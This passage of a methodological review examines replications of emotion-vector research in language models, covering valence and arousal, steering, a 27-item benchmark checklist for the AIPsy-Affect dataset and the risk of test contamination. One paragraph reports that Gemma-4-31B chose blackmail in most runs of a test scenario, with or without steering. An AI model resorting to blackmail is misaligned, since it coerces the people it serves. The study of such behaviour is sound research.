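| Apertus-8B (same study) | Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
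| Gemma-4-E4B (same study) | Apertus-8B | 9 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (same study) | Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

#### Valence and arousal

Valence held up in every combination, but the layers were not all chosen the same way. The first two rows come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the others from whichever layer gave the highest correlation. When Gemma-4-E4B read the Apertus stories, the valence correlation fell almost to zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2. The researchers would probably have reported no clear valence axis if they had used the layer at two-thirds depth. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed little between layers, so the valence information may have moved to another component.

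The arousal correlation depended on which model wrote the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* is the only one of these studies in which each model read each set of stories, so it can separate the writer's effect from the reader's. Changing the writer shifted the correlation by 0.20 to 0.28, compared with 0.04 for changing the reader. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues to arousal, but they haven't checked. With only nine stories per emotion, some of the difference may be due to chance. A second set of stories from each writer would show how much of it is.

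Hollowell's correlation for arousal matches the original almost exactly, but he doesn't count it as replicated. When he repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation dropped to 0.43. The emotions, like the stories, are therefore a sample, and choosing different ones can change the result. He also points out that because each study used only one set of stories, it's impossible to tell whether the remaining differences come from the models or the stories.

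#### Ordinary text

Hollowell also ran his vectors over 47,274 documents from public collections, including books, web pages and conversations with chatbots. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family responded most strongly to the same token, a digit in a placeholder for a person's name. The top 20 responses for each of the 16 fear vectors gave 320 entries in total, but only 72 different peaks. Distinctions such as "frightened" against "scared" hardly show in the strongest responses to ordinary text.

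He found a much better match when he compared how similar two vectors are with how similarly they respond to text. Across all pairs of emotions, the two measures correlated at 0.907. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if activations vary equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' responses equals their cosine similarity, whatever the text is about. Real activations vary less evenly, but similar vectors will still tend to respond alike. Repeating the comparison on patents or recipes would show whether the match depends on the emotional content of the texts.

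#### Steering

Hong generated another 205,200 stories, apparently with Llama itself. Like Claude, Llama tended to prefer activities that activated pleasant emotion vectors. But while a vector's correlation with preferences was positively related to its steering effect in Claude (*r* = 0.85), the relationship was negative in Llama (*r* = −0.96), where only 3 of 35 vectors shifted preferences in the expected direction.

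Hong's explanation is that steering Llama towards a pleasant emotion lowers its preference for harmful activities more than it raises its preference for helpful ones. In an earlier trial with four categories of activity instead of eight, all ten vectors had worked in the expected direction. The sample of activities can evidently change the result too, but it can't explain the difference from Claude, since the original study also used eight categories. The effects in Llama were also very small. Steering towards "content" changed preference scores by 4.6 points, compared with 212 for "blissful" in Claude.

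Hong counts nine of eleven criteria as met. The summary table lists ten as met because it includes the steering correlation, which is large enough but has the wrong sign. Hong chose Llama 3.1 8B because it did best in a trial of several open models, so the results probably overstate how well the original findings extend to other models.

*Gemotions*, a self-published replication in Gemma-4-31B, used 171,000 stories written by Google's Gemini. Its first component again runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. The second, which separates "stubborn" and "vindictive" from "serene" and "nostalgic", is not quite arousal. In the blackmail scenario, the model chose blackmail in 86 per cent of 100 runs without steering, 89 per cent with "desperate" added, 91 per cent with "calm" subtracted and 82 per cent with "calm" added. None of the three steered rates differs significantly from the unsteered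 one, and even the gap between 91 and 82 per cent has a *p*-value of about 0.06, although the project's page says the results demonstrate causal influence.

#### New stories, old recipe

All four replications used new stories, so a quirk of the original stories can't explain the results. But they kept the same 171 emotions and the same or similar instructions, and language models wrote all the stories. A confound such as rule-breaking in the stories about desperation could therefore recur in the new ones. Hollowell lists a test with human-written texts among the experiments still to do.

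AIPsy-Affect could provide that test. Seven of its eight emotions have close equivalents among the 171 ("enraged", "terrified", "grief-stricken", "disgusted", "amazed", "ecstatic" and "vigilant"). Hollowell has released his vectors, so anyone able to run Gemma-2-27B could check whether the "enraged" vector responds more strongly to the 24 rage texts than to either their neutral partners or the terror texts. Success would mean that the vectors also work on texts by a different kind of author, written under different rules.

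A search of arXiv and the web in October 2026 found no study by another group that uses AIPsy-Affect.

### A checklist from 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks provides a standard for checking a new dataset. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini and then 29 experts narrowed them to 445. One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each article. A second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, and the average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52. On a question with three possible answers, that means the two experts agreed about two-thirds of the time, so the review's percentages are approximate.

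Of the 445 articles, 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 12 per cent took their test items only from data that happened to be available, and another 27 per cent took some of their items that way. Only 17 per cent used any random sampling, and 16 per cent reported uncertainty or a statistical test. Bean and colleagues treat test items much as Clark treated words, as a sample from all the items that could represent the ability being tested.

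Their eight recommendations contain 27 items. AIPsy-Affect doesn't rank models, so it is not a benchmark, and a few of the items don't apply to it.

| Recommendation | Item | AIPsy-Affect |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Precise, practical definition | Partly: lists the emotions, but not whose emotion each label records |
| | Scope and exclusions | Met |
| | Separate measures of components | Met: separate labels for emotion and intensity |
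| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated abilities or features | Partly: no control for stakes or surprise |
| | Effect of answer format | Does not apply to activations |
| | Check of automatic answer parsing | Does not apply to activations |
| Build a representative dataset | Sampling strategy | Partly: a full grid of emotions and domains, but one author |
| | Quality check of every item | Partly: word lists and the author's own review, no human panel |
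| | Variations that models are sensitive to | Not met: no paraphrases |
| Acknowledge reuse | Record of reused data | Met: identifies the older texts |
| | Strengths and limits of the older data | Met |
| | Results on old and new data compared | Not met: no probe results for the new set |
| | Reasons for changes | Met |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for contamination | Not met |
| | Held-out items | Not met |
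| | Check of earlier exposure | Not met |
| Use statistics | Sample size and power | Partly: no power calculation for the new set |
| | Uncertainty for all main scores | Partly: *p*-values, but no intervals |
| | Description of human raters | Does not apply: there were none |
| | Measures that allow for disagreement about labels | Not met: one label per text |
| Analyse errors | Common failures | Partly: shows that the classifier favours "disgust" |
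| | Link between failures and confounds | Partly: traces VADER's scores to particular words |
| | Biases in scoring | Partly: overlooks the effect of the "neutral" label on accuracy |
| Justify validity | Relevance to real applications | Partly: explains why it matters for steering, without data from real use |
| | Reasons for the design | Met |
| | Comparison with similar datasets | Met |
| | Limitations and trade-offs | Met |

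By this count, AIPsy-Affect meets 8 of the 27 items, partly meets 10, and fails 6. The other 3 do not apply. The checklist mostly records whether a researcher has addressed an issue, rather than how well. For example, Keeman compares his set with GoEmotions and crowd-enVENT, but he exaggerates how consistently the texts in those two datasets name the emotion. AIPsy-Affect at least partly meets one or more items under every recommendation except the one on contamination.

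### When the test set becomes training data

Keeman has published all 480 texts on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone copy them, so companies that collect training data from the web may include them by accident. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models did noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

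Contamination would affect a probe differently, because probing does not involve asking the model for an answer. Each text in the public files comes with its intended emotion and an identifier such as "B-rage-d1-v1". A model that had memorised the files might recall "rage" when it processed the father's story, and a probe could then detect the emotion word even though Keeman had removed it from the text. Comparing the story with its neutral partner would not rule this out, because the neutral texts are labelled too.

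The six models tested in *Whether, Not Which* could not have trained on its texts, because Meta and Google released the models in 2024, before Keeman published the texts. Models trained after April 2026 need to be checked for memorisation. A researcher could give a model the first half of each text and see whether it completes the rest word for word. The researcher could also change surface details, for example by having a business partner empty a pension fund, and see whether the probe's score falls. The 480 short texts are a tiny part of any training corpus, and a model is unlikely to memorise them from a single copy, but the risk grows as other papers and websites reproduce them.

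Dataset makers often add a canary string, a unique run of random characters that lets developers filter the files out of training data and lets researchers test whether a model was trained on them. Keeman does not mention one, and adding one now would not protect existing copies.

A dataset can also lose its value without any leak. Bean and colleagues liken a popular benchmark to a validation set that researchers use repeatedly until their methods fit that set. Suppose that 20 ways of building a probe all have a true AUROC of 0.90 for categorisation, and that each measured score has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.94 on average, even though it is no better than the others.

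More texts would reduce this kind of luck, but repeated tuning on one set also favors methods that score well because of its flaws. If Keeman's rage texts have shorter sentences than their partners, a method that detects full stops will score higher than one that doesn't, and other researchers will copy it.

A second set of texts, preferably by several new authors and kept private, would solve both problems. Keeman could create one from the planned release by several clinicians by publishing half of the texts and keeping the rest private. A linear probe is only a list of weights, so other researchers could send him theirs, and he could run the model on the private texts and report the scores without sharing the texts.
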